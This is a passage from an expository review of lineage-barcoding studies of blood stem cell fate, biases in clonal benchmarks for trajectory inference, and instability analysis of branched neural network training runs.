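This figure may be too high, partly because the combined program used data from two sisters instead of one. The published methods describe balancing test sets by fate but don't mention keeping a clone's cells together, so a program may also have been trained on one sister and tested on another. On the other hand, if sisters had already begun to diverge, the program would have received a mixture of two states, and measuring RNA and DNA packing in the same cell might have predicted fate better. Jindal and colleagues tried a commercial kit that measures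 both, but it detected 2.6 to 2.9 times fewer distinct barcodes.

Jindal and colleagues' reprogramming experiment with fibroblasts suggests that proteins matter too. On day three, the binding sites of eight transcription factors were more open in cells heading for the off-target outcome than in the other cells, but none of the eight showed a matching difference in RNA. One of them was Zfp281, which pushes cells towards that outcome. The sequencing may have missed a real RNA difference, but they also suggest that partner proteins or chemical changes to the protein may control how active Zfp281 is. A cell could then have the same amount of *Zfp281* RNA as its neighbour but a more active protein, which neither method measures directly.

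Another candidate is DNA methylation, small chemical tags on the DNA that cells copy when they divide. *A mouse model with high clonal barcode diversity* introduced DARLIN, a mouse whose cells can be made to write barcodes into their own DNA, and a method for measuring barcodes, gene expression, DNA methylation and DNA accessibility together in single cells. The lasting resemblance between members of a clone, called clonal memory, was associated with DNA methylation across the genome but not with gene expression or DNA accessibility.

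This may not conflict with Meng and colleagues' results. Accessibility readings from single cells contain many gaps, and differences that are clear in a pooled clone may be too faint to see in one cell. Methylation might also be mainly a record of ancestry. Cells make occasional random errors when they copy the tags, and their descendants inherit the errors, so relatives will have similar patterns even if the patterns have no effect on fate. To establish that methylation is the hidden variable, researchers would need to show that it predicts fate among clones with the same RNA, and ideally that changing it changes the fate.

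RNA can also reflect how a stem cell behaves. The review *Stem Cells, Hematopoiesis and Lineage Tracing* describes experiments in barcoded mice that found "childless" stem cells, which were not producing mature blood cells. This inactivity correlated strongly with a distinctive pattern of gene expression. It may be easier to tell from RNA whether a stem cell is active than to tell which of several similar cell types its descendants will become.

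Separated sisters may also agree because, during the first two days in the same culture, both received a signal that most other cells missed. The signal could have this effect only if it left a lasting change that the sisters carried into their separate wells. That change would still count as a hidden variable, even though it originated outside the cell. The tests show that the cells differed at the time of the split, but not when or how the differences arose.

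### Human clones alone in a well

Researchers can reduce outside influences by putting each founding cell in its own well from the start. In *Human HSPC clones balance stochastic diversification with cytokine-induced differentiation*, Colin, Brook and colleagues (2026) barcoded blood-forming cells from 18 healthy people and sorted them singly into wells. They gave each well one of several mixtures of cytokines, the signalling proteins that direct blood production. At intervals they sequenced half the cells in a well and left the rest in culture. They recovered 3,844 clones with at least two cells, and saw 2,188 clones at two or more time points.

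The cytokines had a strong effect. In a medium containing erythropoietin, the hormone that promotes red cell production, 87% of clones made cells of the red line. Even so, some clones in every medium produced more than one mature type, from 7% in the erythropoietin medium to 48% in a medium designed to favour neutrophils. Colin and colleagues argue that this variety must have come from random variation inside the cells or in their response to the cytokines, because there was no surrounding tissue to affect sister cells differently.

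A medium can change the share of mixed clones just by changing the odds of each fate, without making any cell more or less committed. These figures therefore don't by themselves show that clones were mostly committed in the first medium and mostly undecided in the other. Suppose that every cell is undecided and that researchers look at two cells from each clone. By the mixed-clone formula, about 8% of clones will be mixed if the medium steers 96% of cells to one fate, and 48% will be mixed if it steers 60% to one fate. This is only an illustration, because the real clones had more than two possible fates and often more than two sampled cells.

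The mixed clones are good evidence that ancestry did not fix the fate of every descendant, but weaker evidence for pure chance. Cells in the same well can still touch and signal to one another, and a large clone uses up cytokines as it grows. A dividing cell can also split its proteins unequally between its daughters, making them different from the start.

Some of the variety was already visible in the early RNA. Colin and colleagues took progenitors that could still go two ways, towards either red cells and platelets or basophils, eosinophils and mast cells, and sorted them by what their later-sampled sisters became. Progenitors whose sisters went towards red cells and platelets had more RNA for the regulators GATA1 and LMO2, while those whose sisters went the other way had more for LMO4 and MAX. Because the undecided progenitors contained RNA for regulators of both lines, the team proposed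 that random fluctuations in these regulators help determine which way each cell goes. If so, chance and hidden variables are hard to tell apart, because a fluctuation that happened before the experimenter split the clone and lasted through cell division would look like a hidden variable, while the same fluctuation a day later would look like chance.

### Preference or speed

Researchers have studied blood most closely, but the question also arises for other cells. In *Lineage tracing reveals fate bias and transcriptional memory in human B cells*, Swift, Horns and Quake (2023) used barcodes to measure how much of a B cell's fate comes from within the cell. They note that simple labelling methods had already shown that related cells tend towards similar fates, but how much causes inside and outside the cell each contribute remained largely unknown.

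Many biologists have attributed differences in blood stem cells' output to built-in tendencies, with some stem cells favouring platelets and myeloid cells and others lymphocytes. In *A kinetics-based model of haematopoiesis reveals extrinsic regulation of skewed lineage output*, Rodríguez-Correa, Grünschläger and colleagues (2026) propose instead that stem cells differ mainly in how quickly they start producing blood, and that competition with other cells turns this difference in speed into a difference in the types of cells they produce.

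They transplanted single mouse stem cells, together with ordinary supporting marrow, into mice whose own blood production they had destroyed with radiation. The first group had 54 mice. They measured the blood every four weeks and fitted a curve to each stem cell's contribution:

x(t) = A(t − τ) / (1 + ((t − τ)/θ)^n)

for times t after the delay τ, and zero before it. Here x is the share of blood cells descended from the transplanted stem cell, A sets how steeply the share rises at first, and θ and n determine when it peaks and how quickly it declines. A stem cell with a short delay is fast and one with a long delay is slow. The team later repeated the approach with 278 more single stem cells, transplanted in pairs that they could tell apart by colour.

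Fast stem cells produced a burst of all types of blood cell and then ran out. Lymphocytes live longer than myeloid cells, so the surviving descendants of a fast stem cell were increasingly lymphocytes as time passed. Slow stem cells first made platelets, then myeloid cells, and only much later lymphocytes. A researcher would therefore classify the same stem cell differently depending on the week. The slowest stem cells made only platelets in the first mouse, but they made myeloid cells and lymphocytes after a second transplant, so the restriction was not permanent.

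According to Rodríguez-Correa and colleagues, competition exaggerates the difference. The body keeps the number of each type of mature cell within limits. Fast stem cells fill the available places first, and slow ones contribute only as places open up. Myeloid cells die sooner, so their places open first and the slow stem cells mostly make myeloid cells. In support of this, a mathematical model with such limits matched the data better than one without them. The numbers of mature cells also varied much less between mice than the numbers of stem cells did, which would be surprising if nothing regulated mature cell numbers.

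Rodríguez-Correa and colleagues first tested the idea by using LARRY barcodes to count the stem cells that had settled in each mouse. In mice with more of these cells, the average output leaned further towards platelets and myeloid cells, but this is only a correlation between mice. A more direct test used mice without a working *Rag2* gene, which cannot make mature lymphocytes. The team transplanted 154 normal stem cells into these mice, one or two at a time, along with supporting marrow that had the same defect, so no other cells could compete to produce mature lymphocytes. Slow stem cells lost their lean towards myeloid cells, while fast ones produced about the same mix as in normal mice. Both kinds of mouse contained fast and slow stem cells, which suggests that speed does not depend on what the competitors can make.

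This experiment changes the cells' surroundings directly and shows that the output of slow stem cells depends on those surroundings. Stem cells could still have biases of their own. The shortage of lymphocytes in these mice is unusually large, and even cells with a mild myeloid bias might help fill it. The comparison is also small, with 11 slow stem cells in the mice without *Rag2* and 16 in normal mice.

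In a version of the sister experiment, the same team collected the stem cells that six of the original cells had produced and transplanted about 500 of them one by one into new mice. Only 9.9% of these daughters contributed detectably to the blood, against 36.3% of the first-generation cells, and only one reached its parent's share of the blood at 24 weeks. The daughters that did contribute generally started sooner than the parent and produced proportionally more lymphocytes. Rodríguez-Correa and colleagues take this as evidence that speed is a property of the cell itself and changes in one direction as stem cells divide. The daughters resembled one another more than they resembled the parent, so a researcher who treated parent and daughter as repeats of one trial would have mistaken a systematic change for chance.

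Meng and colleagues' findings fit this account better than one might expect. Their platelet-only clones had gene expression typical of inactive stem cells with low output, and their clones that made everything had gene expression typical of dividing cells, so these could be the slow and fast stem cells. The open lymphocyte regions would then mark how far a clone had progressed as well as what it could make. Meng and colleagues did not change the surroundings, and Rodríguez-Correa and colleagues did not measure DNA packing in their competition tests. Neither study therefore settles whether the packing causes the bias towards certain cell types or accompanies the change in speed.

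Weinreb and colleagues' result in separate mice is open to the same doubt. Sisters agreed on the dominant fate 71% of the time, but the mice had been prepared in the same way and a clone would have met similar competition in each, so sisters that inherited only a similar speed could have ended up with the same mixture of blood cells. One test would be to put some sisters in normal mice and others in mice that lack lymphocytes. If the sisters still agreed, they probably inherited a preference for certain cell types. If they agreed only within the same kind of mouse, the shared property was more likely speed. Rodríguez-Correa and colleagues compared different stem cells in the two kinds of mouse, so their data show how the averages changed but not what a given clone would have done in the other kind.

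## Barcode data as a test of trajectory inference

The LARRY experiments also let researchers grade trajectory inference. A program predicts what each early cell will become from the RNA counts alone, and the barcodes then show what the cell's sisters became. Unlike the 2018 comparison of group averages, this tests predictions for individual cells. In 2020, Weinreb and colleagues graded three programs by how well they predicted whether cells sampled on day two were biased towards neutrophils or monocytes.

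### Three programs against the clones

One of the three, Population Balance Analysis, was the team's own 2018 method, based on the bookkeeping equation for cell density. FateID works backwards from the mature cells. It trains a classifier to recognise each mature type, uses it to label the most similar slightly younger cells, adds these to the training data and repeats until it reaches the youngest cells.

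Waddington-OT relies on optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material from one arrangement to another at the lowest total cost. The material here is the population of cells, and the cost of linking an early cell to a late one is the squared difference in their gene expression. The program looks for the amounts m(i,j) that minimise

Σ m(i,j) · |x(i) − y(j)|²

where x(i) is the expression profile of early cell i and y(j) that of late cell j. The amounts leaving each early cell and arriving at each late cell must add up to fixed totals, and an early cell's total is larger if the program expects it to leave more descendants.

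Suppose two early cells sit at 1 and 2 on an expression scale, and the late cells are a monocyte at 0 and a neutrophil at 3. Linking 1 with 0 and 2 with 3 gives squared distances that sum to 1 + 1 = 2, while the opposite pairing gives 4 + 4 = 8, so the program picks the first pairing, which has the smaller total. An extra term in the calculation spreads each early cell's links over several late cells, which allows fate probabilities between 0 and 1. If an unmeasured property sent the cell at 1 to the neutrophil fate, the program would get it wrong, and so would any other method that relied on this scale alone.

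All three programs' predictions of the cells' fate bias had a correlation below 0.26 with the observed bias. Predictions from clonal data, tested on held-out clones, had a correlation of 0.5. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that a linear prediction explains, which was less than 7% for the programs and 25% for the clonal data.

A clone's measured lean comes from a handful of late cells, so even a perfect forecast of the true odds would correlate with it at less than 1, and a score of 0.5 is better than it may look. Chance events after day two lower the score further, as do hidden variables, which the separated sisters gave evidence for. These problems affect every method that starts from a day-two cell's RNA.

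The gap between 0.26 and 0.5 has a different cause, which is that the three programs failed to use information about fate in the RNA counts. The held-out clones shared no barcodes with the clones behind the predictions, so only the cells' RNA could connect the two. The team also used the clonal data to choose ten genes, which predicted fate better than any of the programs did. The programs also missed an early split among the progenitors, some of which already tended to become neutrophils and others monocytes.

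One likely reason is that such programs compute similarity across all the variable genes at once. If a program weights 2,000 genes equally and they all differ by similar amounts, ten genes contribute only 0.5% of the squared distance between two cells. Differences in the cell cycle or random gaps in the counts can easily outweigh that contribution. Clones can provide the information missing from a snapshot about which ten genes deserve more weight.

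### What the programs got right

The same data supported some common uses of trajectory inference. Weinreb and colleagues found that clones progressed consistently along pseudotime from day to day, so the inferred order reflected maturation. Tronstad, Karlsson and Dahlin (2025), in *MultistageOT*, reached a similar conclusion with a newer program that links cells through a series of small steps, whereas ordinary optimal transport makes one jump from early cells to late ones. They divided the cultured LARRY cells into 12 subsets so that the calculation would fit on a laptop, and found that pseudotime tended to rise with the day each cell was sampled.

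Ordering cells along a path is easier than predicting their fate. Most of the RNA change during maturation runs in one direction, so a program can rank cells by maturity without information about the few genes that separate one fate from another. MultistageOT also receives the starting cells and the most mature cells as input, so the direction is set in advance.

Weinreb and colleagues also compared the family tree of cell types inferred from snapshots of gene expression with the one they built from shared clones. The two trees agreed closely in culture, with a correlation of 0.93, and less well in mice, with a correlation of 0.58. The heavy loss of transplanted cells may explain part of the drop, but the culture result is still a poor guide to how well the inference works in an animal.

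The clones showed that monocytes form by two routes, which leave a lasting imprint on the mature cells. Even a good tree misses this if it has only one branch for each cell type.

Zebrafish embryos offer a test in a whole developing animal. In 2018, Wagner, Klein and their colleagues sequenced more than 92,000 cells from the first day of development and used the RNA to build a map of cell states. They also barcoded cells in embryos to see where related cells ended up on the map. Clones often followed the paths the map suggested, but in one case two independent lineages arrived at similar states. A program that assumes similar cells have a recent common ancestor would get such a case wrong, and sequencing more cells would not correct the error.

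### CoSpar

If clones carry information that snapshots lack, a program can use them as input. CoSpar ("coherent, sparse optimization") does this by building a transition map T, where T(i,j) is the share of early cell i's descendants that end up in the state of late cell j. Barcodes leave most of this map undetermined because they show which cells belong to the same clone but not which early cell produced which late cell, and many cells have no relative in the other sample.

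CoSpar fills the gaps with two assumptions. One is that each cell can reach only a few states during the experiment, which makes the map sparse. The other is that cells in similar states have similar prospects, which makes it coherent. Formally, the program looks for the map that minimises

‖T‖₁ + α‖LT‖₂  subject to  ‖P(t₂) − P(t₁)T‖₂ ≤ ε

The first term adds up the entries of T, so it favours maps with few links. The second term grows when similar early cells have different links, and α sets its weight. P(t₁) and P(t₂) describe how each clone is spread over the cell states at the two times, so the condition requires the map to carry every clone from its early distribution to its late one, to within a small error ε.

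Solving this exactly would be slow, so the program approximates it by repeating three operations. It starts with a table in which every link has the same strength. For each early cell, it deletes weak links, usually those below 10 to 20% of the strength of that cell's strongest link. Next it deletes all links between different clones and rescales the rest so that the links within each clone add up to one, which keeps a few very large clones from dominating the map. Finally, it averages each link with those of similar early and late cells, using a network that connects every cell to its 20 nearest neighbours. This gives links to cells that had no relatives in the other sample. Three rounds are usually enough for the map to settle.

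Suppose an early cell X has three neutrophils and one monocyte among its late relatives, and a similar early cell Y, from another clone, has four neutrophils. If the averaging weighted the two equally, X's estimated chance of becoming a neutrophil would rise from 75% to 87.5%. That correction is sensible if X's monocyte arose by chance. If X and Y differed in some hidden way, the averaging would blur a real difference. The developers acknowledge that CoSpar cannot distinguish the two cases.

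CoSpar's developers tested it on the neutrophil and monocyte fates in the LARRY data. Ordinary optimal transport, without barcodes, reached a correlation of up to 0.54 with the fate bias they calculated from all the clones. This is about twice what the three programs tested by Weinreb and colleagues achieved, but the scoring was different, and the best attainable score was about 0.72, compared with 0.5 in the original test. CoSpar reached 0.69 without barcodes and 0.68 with barcodes from day six only.

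With the day-six clones included, it hardly mattered how the developers measured the distance between cells, a benefit of the barcodes that was not apparent at first. Without clones, the score of 0.69 depended on that choice. Other measures gave worse results, and a different one was best in a second dataset, on reprogrammed fibroblasts. A researcher without clones would not have known which to use.

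Barcodes also helped when the clones were few and uninformative. CoSpar's developers took Biddy and colleagues' reprogramming data and kept only the 10% of clones whose members were least consistent in their outcomes. CoSpar still found 73 of 100 genes that the original study had linked to reprogramming success or failure, while the original method found about a quarter.

A third test checked CoSpar's map by experiment rather than against clones. In lung cells grown from human stem cells, the map linked the gene for a receptor, LIFR, to dividing cells that were not yet biased towards any fate. CoSpar's developers added LIF, the signalling protein that binds this receptor, for two days. The cultures then had about three times as many cells, and the proportion that became the intended lung cell type fell to about a fifth of its usual level.

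### Other programs that use barcodes

LineageOT combines barcodes with optimal transport. For each clone in the late sample, it estimates what the common ancestor looked like at the earlier time, then links the early cells to these estimated ancestors instead of to the late cells. The original version ignores barcodes in the early sample. *Cellular proliferation biases clonal lineage tracing and trajectory inference* (Bonham-Carter and Schiebinger, 2024) extended it to include them. In simulations where the early sample captured 80% of the cells with a readable barcode, the correlation between the estimated and true fate probabilities rose from about 0.6 to over 0.9. The advantage shrank steadily as the capture rate fell, and most real experiments have low rates.

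More recently, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, trained a neural network on pairs of early and late cells to generate possible futures for a cell. The network combines an early cell's state with a random draw and outputs one late state. Repeating this many times gives a spread of outcomes, and the share of neutrophils among them is the cell's estimated chance of becoming a neutrophil.

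The researchers trained one version of the model on pairs of cells matched by similar gene expression and another on pairs that shared a barcode. For blood cells between day two and day six, barcodes raised the correlation with the reference fate probabilities from 0.705 to 0.803 and cut the average error from 0.223 to 0.119. For reprogrammed fibroblasts, the correlation rose from 0.727 to 0.795, but the average error fell only from 0.211 to 0.191.

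Adding the barcodes made the predicted final population match the real one slightly less well in both datasets. This is a useful warning because developers often judge a program by whether it reproduces the mix of late cells, which it can do while linking the wrong early cells to each fate.

Yang and colleagues also gave barcode pairs to two programs that assign each starting state a single future. In the blood data, this did not reduce either program's average error in the probabilities. Such a program can output only 0 or 1, so if the true chance is 70%, its error is at least 0.3 however good its training pairs are.

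Many patient samples are taken at a single time point, so there is no earlier sample to pair them with. *Deciphering Cell Fate and Clonal Dynamics via Integrative Single-Cell Lineage Modeling* (Fu, Mathew and colleagues, 2025) presents Clonotrace, a program designed partly for such samples. It is mainly applied to T cells, whose receptor genes differ between clones and so work as natural barcodes. Clonotrace maps how each clone's cells are spread over expression states, then groups clones with similar spreads. Two young cells with nearly the same RNA may belong to clones in different groups, such as one that produces only monocytes and one that also produces neutrophils, and Clonotrace looks for genes that distinguish such cells.

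Fu and colleagues tested this by assigning invented clones to 34,782 real blood cells, so they knew the right answer. The program's estimated probabilities correlated with the true ones at 0.89 for clones that could make both types and 0.79 for clones that could make one. It recovered 1,199 of 1,898 genes linked to the difference, along with 154 false ones. In a harder simulation, which used T cells from brain tumours and only a slight difference between clones, it recovered 183 of 776 genes. These results show that the method works when clones behave as its designers assumed. Real clones may not behave that way, so developers keep using the LARRY data as a substitute for a known answer.

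### Fast-growing clones

The clones are an imperfect substitute. Experimenters can use an early cell in a benchmark only if they sequence it, read its barcode and find at least one of its relatives in the late sample. A clone with many late cells is more likely to meet the last condition.

Let s be the chance that the experimenter sequences an early cell and reads its barcode, q the same chance for a late cell, and g the number of late cells in the clone. The chance of missing all the late cells is (1 − q)^g, so an early cell enters the benchmark with probability

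s · [1 − (1 − q)^g]

Bonham-Carter and Schiebinger give an example with two cell types, A and B, that are equally common at the early time. An A cell leaves one late cell and a B cell leaves two. The experimenter captures half the cells each time and reads every barcode, so s and q are both 0.5. The probability of seeing a clone at both times is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for an A cell and 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375 for a B cell, so A makes up 2/5 of the clones seen at both times and B makes up 3/5. A researcher who counted only these clones would conclude that B was 1.5 times as common as A at the early time, though the early sample as a whole would contain them in equal numbers.

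The distortion grows as the capture rate falls. For small q, the expression in brackets is close to q × g, so clones enter almost in proportion to their size. At a capture rate of 1%, the proportions in the example become about 1/3 and 2/3. At 100% the distortion disappears, but cells whose descendants have all died never appear at any capture rate, so the benchmark describes only the prospects of cells whose lineages survived.

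The problem also seems to have occurred in a real experiment on blood cells. About 90% of the day-five cells in clones seen at both times were progenitors, compared with 50 to 70% when cells were selected in the other ways. Either faster growth of the progenitors or a high death rate among the clones of the more mature cells would explain this. Bonham-Carter and Schiebinger could not decide between these explanations because the experiment did not measure growth and death rates.

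They simulated how the bias affects the programs. In one simulation, all the cells of one type left eight descendants each, while most cells of the other type left two. Once the early capture rate fell to about 40%, CoSpar's correlation with the true fate probabilities was about 0.1 lower than in a population with equal growth. The ranges of the repeated runs overlapped, so this result is tentative. The correlation for the extended version of LineageOT fell by a similar amount, but at high capture rates. At low rates it had few clones seen at both times and relied mainly on clones seen at only one time, which do not have this bias. The researchers suggest using the single-time clones to correct the proportions in the rest, but they have not yet shown that this works.

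Growth can also distort a clone's apparent fate. For example, a cell might divide once and send one daughter towards each fate. If the monocyte daughter then goes through three rounds of division and the neutrophil daughter only one, the clone ends up with eight monocytes and two neutrophils. By the usual measure, its dominant fate is monocyte, with an 80% share, although the original split was even. CoSpar's transition map has the same problem. Because it counts descendants, it cannot separate a preference for one fate from faster division after the choice.

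### Sisters in both the training and the test data

Programs that learn from clonal data can also score well without learning anything that would apply to a new clone. Researchers usually divide the cells at random into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, then rotate. Each early cell is labeled with the fate of its clone, so early sisters share a label. If one sister is in the training data and another in the test data, the program can find the first and copy its label.

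Cang and Sun (2026), in *Cell-level random splits leak group-owned answers in single-cell benchmarks*, measured how much this inflates scores. A test cell from a clone of m early cells has at least one sister in the training data with probability

1 − 5^(−(m−1))

which is 0 for a lone cell, 80% for a pair and 96% for a group of three. Copying also requires the program to recognise the sister from its RNA. So Cang and Sun checked, for test cells with a sister in training, how often the most similar training cell really was a sister. They compared LARRY blood cells, CellTag-labelled fibroblasts undergoing reprogramming, and lung cancer cells treated with a drug.

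| | LARRY blood cells | CellTag reprogramming | Lung cancer cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early cells | 1,167 | 2,606 | 3,280 |
| Clones | 785 | 1,066 | 651 |
| Test cells with a sister in training | 48% | 72% | 94% |
| Of these, nearest training cell is a sister | 3.9% | 43.5% | 0.8% |
| Inflation of the score (nats) | 0.011 | 0.102 | 0.003 |

The last row shows how much a standard score improved when the researchers divided the cells at random instead of keeping whole clones together. The score is based on the log of the probability the model gave to the actual fate, measured in nats. An improvement of 0.1 nats means about 10% more probability on the right answer, so the inflation for LARRY is about 1%. These figures are for a simple linear model. More flexible models gained up to 0.031 nats on LARRY and 0.241 on CellTag.

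The cancer cells had the most sisters in the training data but the least inflation, because the drug had changed them so much that sisters no longer resembled one another. LARRY sisters are fairly similar, but so are many unrelated progenitors, so a cell's nearest neighbour is seldom its sister. The fibroblast clones stayed much closer together, and one contained 109 early cells.

This matters for Jindal and colleagues' results because they divided cells at random without regard to clones. Cang and Sun repeated the RNA part of their blood experiment and got 72.5% accuracy with the original division and 71.9% with whole clones held out, so copying probably contributed little to the published figure of 75.6%. In the reprogramming experiment, holding out whole clones reduced accuracy from 70.9% to 55.8%, while always guessing the most common outcome would give about 47%. Much of the apparent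 success in predicting reprogramming from day-three RNA therefore came from recognising sisters. Cang and Sun did not repeat the predictions that combined RNA with DNA packing, so it is unknown how much copying helped those.

They confirmed the explanation by shuffling the outcomes among clones, so that cells in the same clone still shared an outcome but any real connection between RNA and fate was removed. When they split the cells randomly into training and test sets, a program still predicted the shuffled outcomes of the reprogramming cells 55% of the time. When they held out whole clones for testing, it was right 44% of the time, no better than chance.

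The 2020 comparison is less exposed to this problem because Population Balance Analysis, Waddington-OT and FateID received no clonal outcomes that they could copy, and the correlation of 0.5 came from held-out clones.

One of Cang and Sun's results resembles Weinreb and colleagues' evidence for hidden variables. Cang and Sun wrote a rule that ignores RNA. If a test cell has a sister in the training data, the rule predicts the sister's fate, and otherwise it predicts the overall mix of fates. On the LARRY data, the rule scored 0.844 nats (lower is better), while a linear model trained on RNA and tested on clones absent from its training data scored 0.914. A relative again seemed to predict fate better than gene expression did.

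But the rule succeeds because of how the researchers assigned the answers. Neither early sister had an observed fate of its own, so both were given the fate of the same late relatives. Copying one sister's fate to the other is therefore always correct, and would be even if each clone's fate had been decided by coin toss after day two. In Weinreb and colleagues' test, the sisters matured in separate wells and their fates sometimes differed, so their agreement, unlike that of two early sisters in a benchmark, is evidence about the cells.

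Splitting cells at random also makes results look more precise than they are, because sister cells are not independent. Cang and Sun estimate that, for judging the linear model's score, the 1,167 LARRY cells were equivalent to about 608 independent cells, and the 2,606 CellTag cells to only about 60. Small differences between programs on such data may therefore be due to chance.

### Fates that the sample missed

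Each clone's observed fate also depends on how many of its late cells the experimenter happened to sequence. A clone that makes neutrophils and monocytes in equal numbers will appear to make only one type 25% of the time if three of its cells are sequenced, and 3% of the time if six are. With six cells, a clone with an 80:20 mix will still appear to make only one type 26% of the time.

Cang and Sun's LARRY data typically had six late cells per clone, even after they excluded clones with fewer than three. In the CellTag data, where they set no minimum, the measured fate of more than half the early cells was based on a single late cell. A clone with only one sampled late cell looks fully committed, whatever it really produced. Undersampling therefore makes fates look more settled than they are, whereas barcode collisions make them look less settled.

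Sampling only a few cells per clone also limits how well any program can score. If each cell in a clone has a 70% chance of becoming a monocyte and the sample contains three cells, most of them will be monocytes only 78% of the time. A program that estimated the odds exactly and predicted "monocyte" would be marked wrong the other 22% of the time. This affects good and bad programs alike, so it narrows the differences between their scores.

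Excluding clones with few captured cells makes the benchmark's answers more reliable, but it worsens the growth bias and leaves a less representative set of cells. Suppose two cell types are equally common, their clones contain 10 and 20 late cells respectively, and the experimenter captures a tenth of all late cells. The larger clones make up 57% of the benchmark if a clone needs only one captured cell to be included, and 82% if it needs three.

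Sequencing more cells would reduce both problems, but the barcode data would still come from cells grown in a dish or transplanted into mice. Biologists mostly want to apply trajectory inference to undisturbed tissue, where the surroundings differ, and the experiments with cytokine mixtures and with mice that lack lymphocytes showed how much surroundings can change what a clone makes. A program that learns fate odds from LARRY cultures may therefore be accurate for those cultures but wrong about the same progenitors in an ordinary mouse, and no current benchmark of this kind would reveal the error.

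## Branching training runs with different data order

Biologists compare sister cells because they cannot watch the same cell develop twice. The sisters exist only after the barcoded cell divides, and some already differ by the time the experimenter separates them.

Researchers who train neural networks can avoid this problem because a complete checkpoint is a file that can be copied exactly. They can branch a run at any step, even before training starts, train as many copies as their computing budget allows, and return to the same checkpoint a year later.

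Fates are harder to compare in networks than in cells, though. A biologist can recognise a mature cell as a neutrophil or a monocyte and count the matches. Two fully trained networks almost never have the same weights and usually have about the same accuracy, so comparing either one doesn't help much in deciding whether they reached the same outcome.

### Instability analysis

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, compared finished networks by looking at what lies between them. Their procedure, instability analysis, works as follows:

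1. Train a network from random weights for k steps.
2. Make two copies of it.
3. Train both copies to the end, each with its own random data order and data augmentation.
4. Mix the two finished sets of weights in varying proportions, which gives a series of networks on the straight line between them, and measure the error of each.
5. Record how far the error rises along the line.

The rise is the error barrier:

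barrier(W₁, W₂) = max over α of E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − [E(W₁) + E(W₂)] / 2

Here E(W) is the share of images that a network with weights W classifies wrongly, and α runs from 0 to 1. The first term is the highest error anywhere on the line, and the second is the average error of the two finished networks. Frankle and colleagues checked 30 evenly spaced values of α and averaged the barrier over nine samples, from three initializations with three data orders each. They called a network stable if the barrier was below 2 percentage points, a margin that allows for measurement noise.

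Suppose two copies made at step 0 finish with errors of 8% and 9%, and the errors at five evenly spaced points on the line from one to the other are 8, 41, 88, 45 and 9%. The barrier is 88 − 8.5 = 79.5 points, so the network was unstable at step 0. Two copies made later also finish at 8% and 9%, but the errors along the line between them are 8, 8.7, 9.3, 9.2 and 9%. The barrier is 0.8 points, so the network counts as stable at that step.

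A barrier can arise because averaging two good sets of weights can produce a bad one. For example, a network that multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b reproduces its input when ab = 1. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both do this, but their midpoint, (0, 0), outputs zero for every input. Larger networks have many equivalent solutions of this kind, since reordering the units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the output unchanged. A high barrier therefore shows that two networks' weights are in different regions, but the networks may still behave alike.

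Researchers call a near-zero barrier "linear mode connectivity", where a mode is a solution that training can reach. The test is demanding because the path must be straight. Earlier studies found that a curved path of low error usually joins even independently trained networks, so almost every pair would pass if curved paths counted.

### When the outcome settled

Frankle and colleagues applied the procedure to five image classifiers. When they branched at step 0, only LeNet, a small network for reading handwritten digits, was stable. For the other four, the error on the line between the two copies rose to the level of random guessing, even though the copies had started from identical weights. All four became stable when branched later in training. In the table, an epoch is one pass through the training data.

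| Network | Images | Stable from | Share of training | Test error at that point | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Initialization | 0% | Chance level | 1.7% |
| VGG-16 | Small photographs in 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | Step 1,000 | 1.5% | About 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-20 | Small photographs in 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | Step 2,000 | 3% | About 25% | 8.3% |
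| Inception-v3 | Large photographs in 1,000 classes (ImageNet) | Epoch 28 | 16% | 33% | 22% |
| ResNet-50 | Large photographs in 1,000 classes (ImageNet) | Epoch 18 | 20% | 55% | 24% |

None of the larger networks was close to fully trained when it became stable. ResNet-50 still misclassified more than half the test images, and the weights of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 were closer to their random starting values than to their final ones.

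The region that the copies share is also wide. Two copies of ResNet-20 branched at step 2,000 ended up more than half as far apart as a network travels over all of training. Every network on the line between them worked as well as the two copies, so training noise could still move the weights a long way without producing a barrier.

The times in the table are based on error on the test images. When the researchers measured error on the training images instead, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any step they tried. The barrier also falls gradually as k increases, so a stricter or looser cut-off than 2 points would change the times. Like an average over a group of cells, an average over nine samples can combine different outcomes. A mean barrier of 40 points could come from nine moderate barriers, or from some pairs that shared a region and others with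 barriers of 80 points.

Copies branched later start from a different network state, but they also have less time to drift apart. Two copies made one step before the end would agree whatever the state of the network. To separate the two effects, Frankle and colleagues repeated the experiment with ResNet-20 and VGG-16 and trained every copy for the full number of steps, however late they had made it. They also restarted the learning rate schedule, so copies of a partly trained network went back to the large steps normally used at the start. The barriers were indistinguishable from the original ones, so the shorter training time had not produced the stability. The team reported this control only for the two CIFAR-10 networks. It would have mattered more for the ImageNet networks, where copies made at the point of stability had 16 to 20% less training time.

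A stable checkpoint resembles a committed cell, but chance may have produced the commitment. Up to about step 2,000, the order of the images could change which region a ResNet-20 ended in. After that, every copy inherited the effects of the early batches through its weights. The same problem arises with Colin and colleagues' blood progenitors. With a network, though, the researcher can split the run at earlier steps until the copies no longer end in the same region, which shows roughly when chance stopped affecting which region they reach.

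### Pruned networks

Frankle and colleagues developed the method partly to explain a puzzle about pruning, the deletion of weights from a network. Engineers can often delete 90% of a trained network's weights and, after a little more training, lose no accuracy, but networks that small are hard to train from the start. The lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin proposed in 2019, conjectures that a randomly initialized network already contains a small subnetwork that could have reached full accuracy by itself. To find one, they trained the full network, deleted the smallest weights, returned the others to their initial values and trained again. This worked for small networks but failed for larger ones. A ResNet-20 cut to 16.8% of its weights finished 3.2 percentage points less accurate than the full network.

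Instability analysis showed that, at these extreme levels of pruning, the subnetworks that reached full accuracy were the ones that were stable to training noise. When the team returned the ResNet-20 weights to their values at step 500 instead of step 0, the subnetwork became stable and also reached full accuracy. Subnetworks of ResNet-50 became stable at epoch 5, compared with epoch 18 for the full network. The link between stability and accuracy is a correlation, because weights from step 500 differ from initial weights in ways other than stability, including having learned something. The link is also limited to certain levels of pruning, since even a randomly pruned ResNet-20 reached full accuracy with more than 80% of its weights left, and no subnetwork did with fewer than 13.4% left.

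### Parents and children

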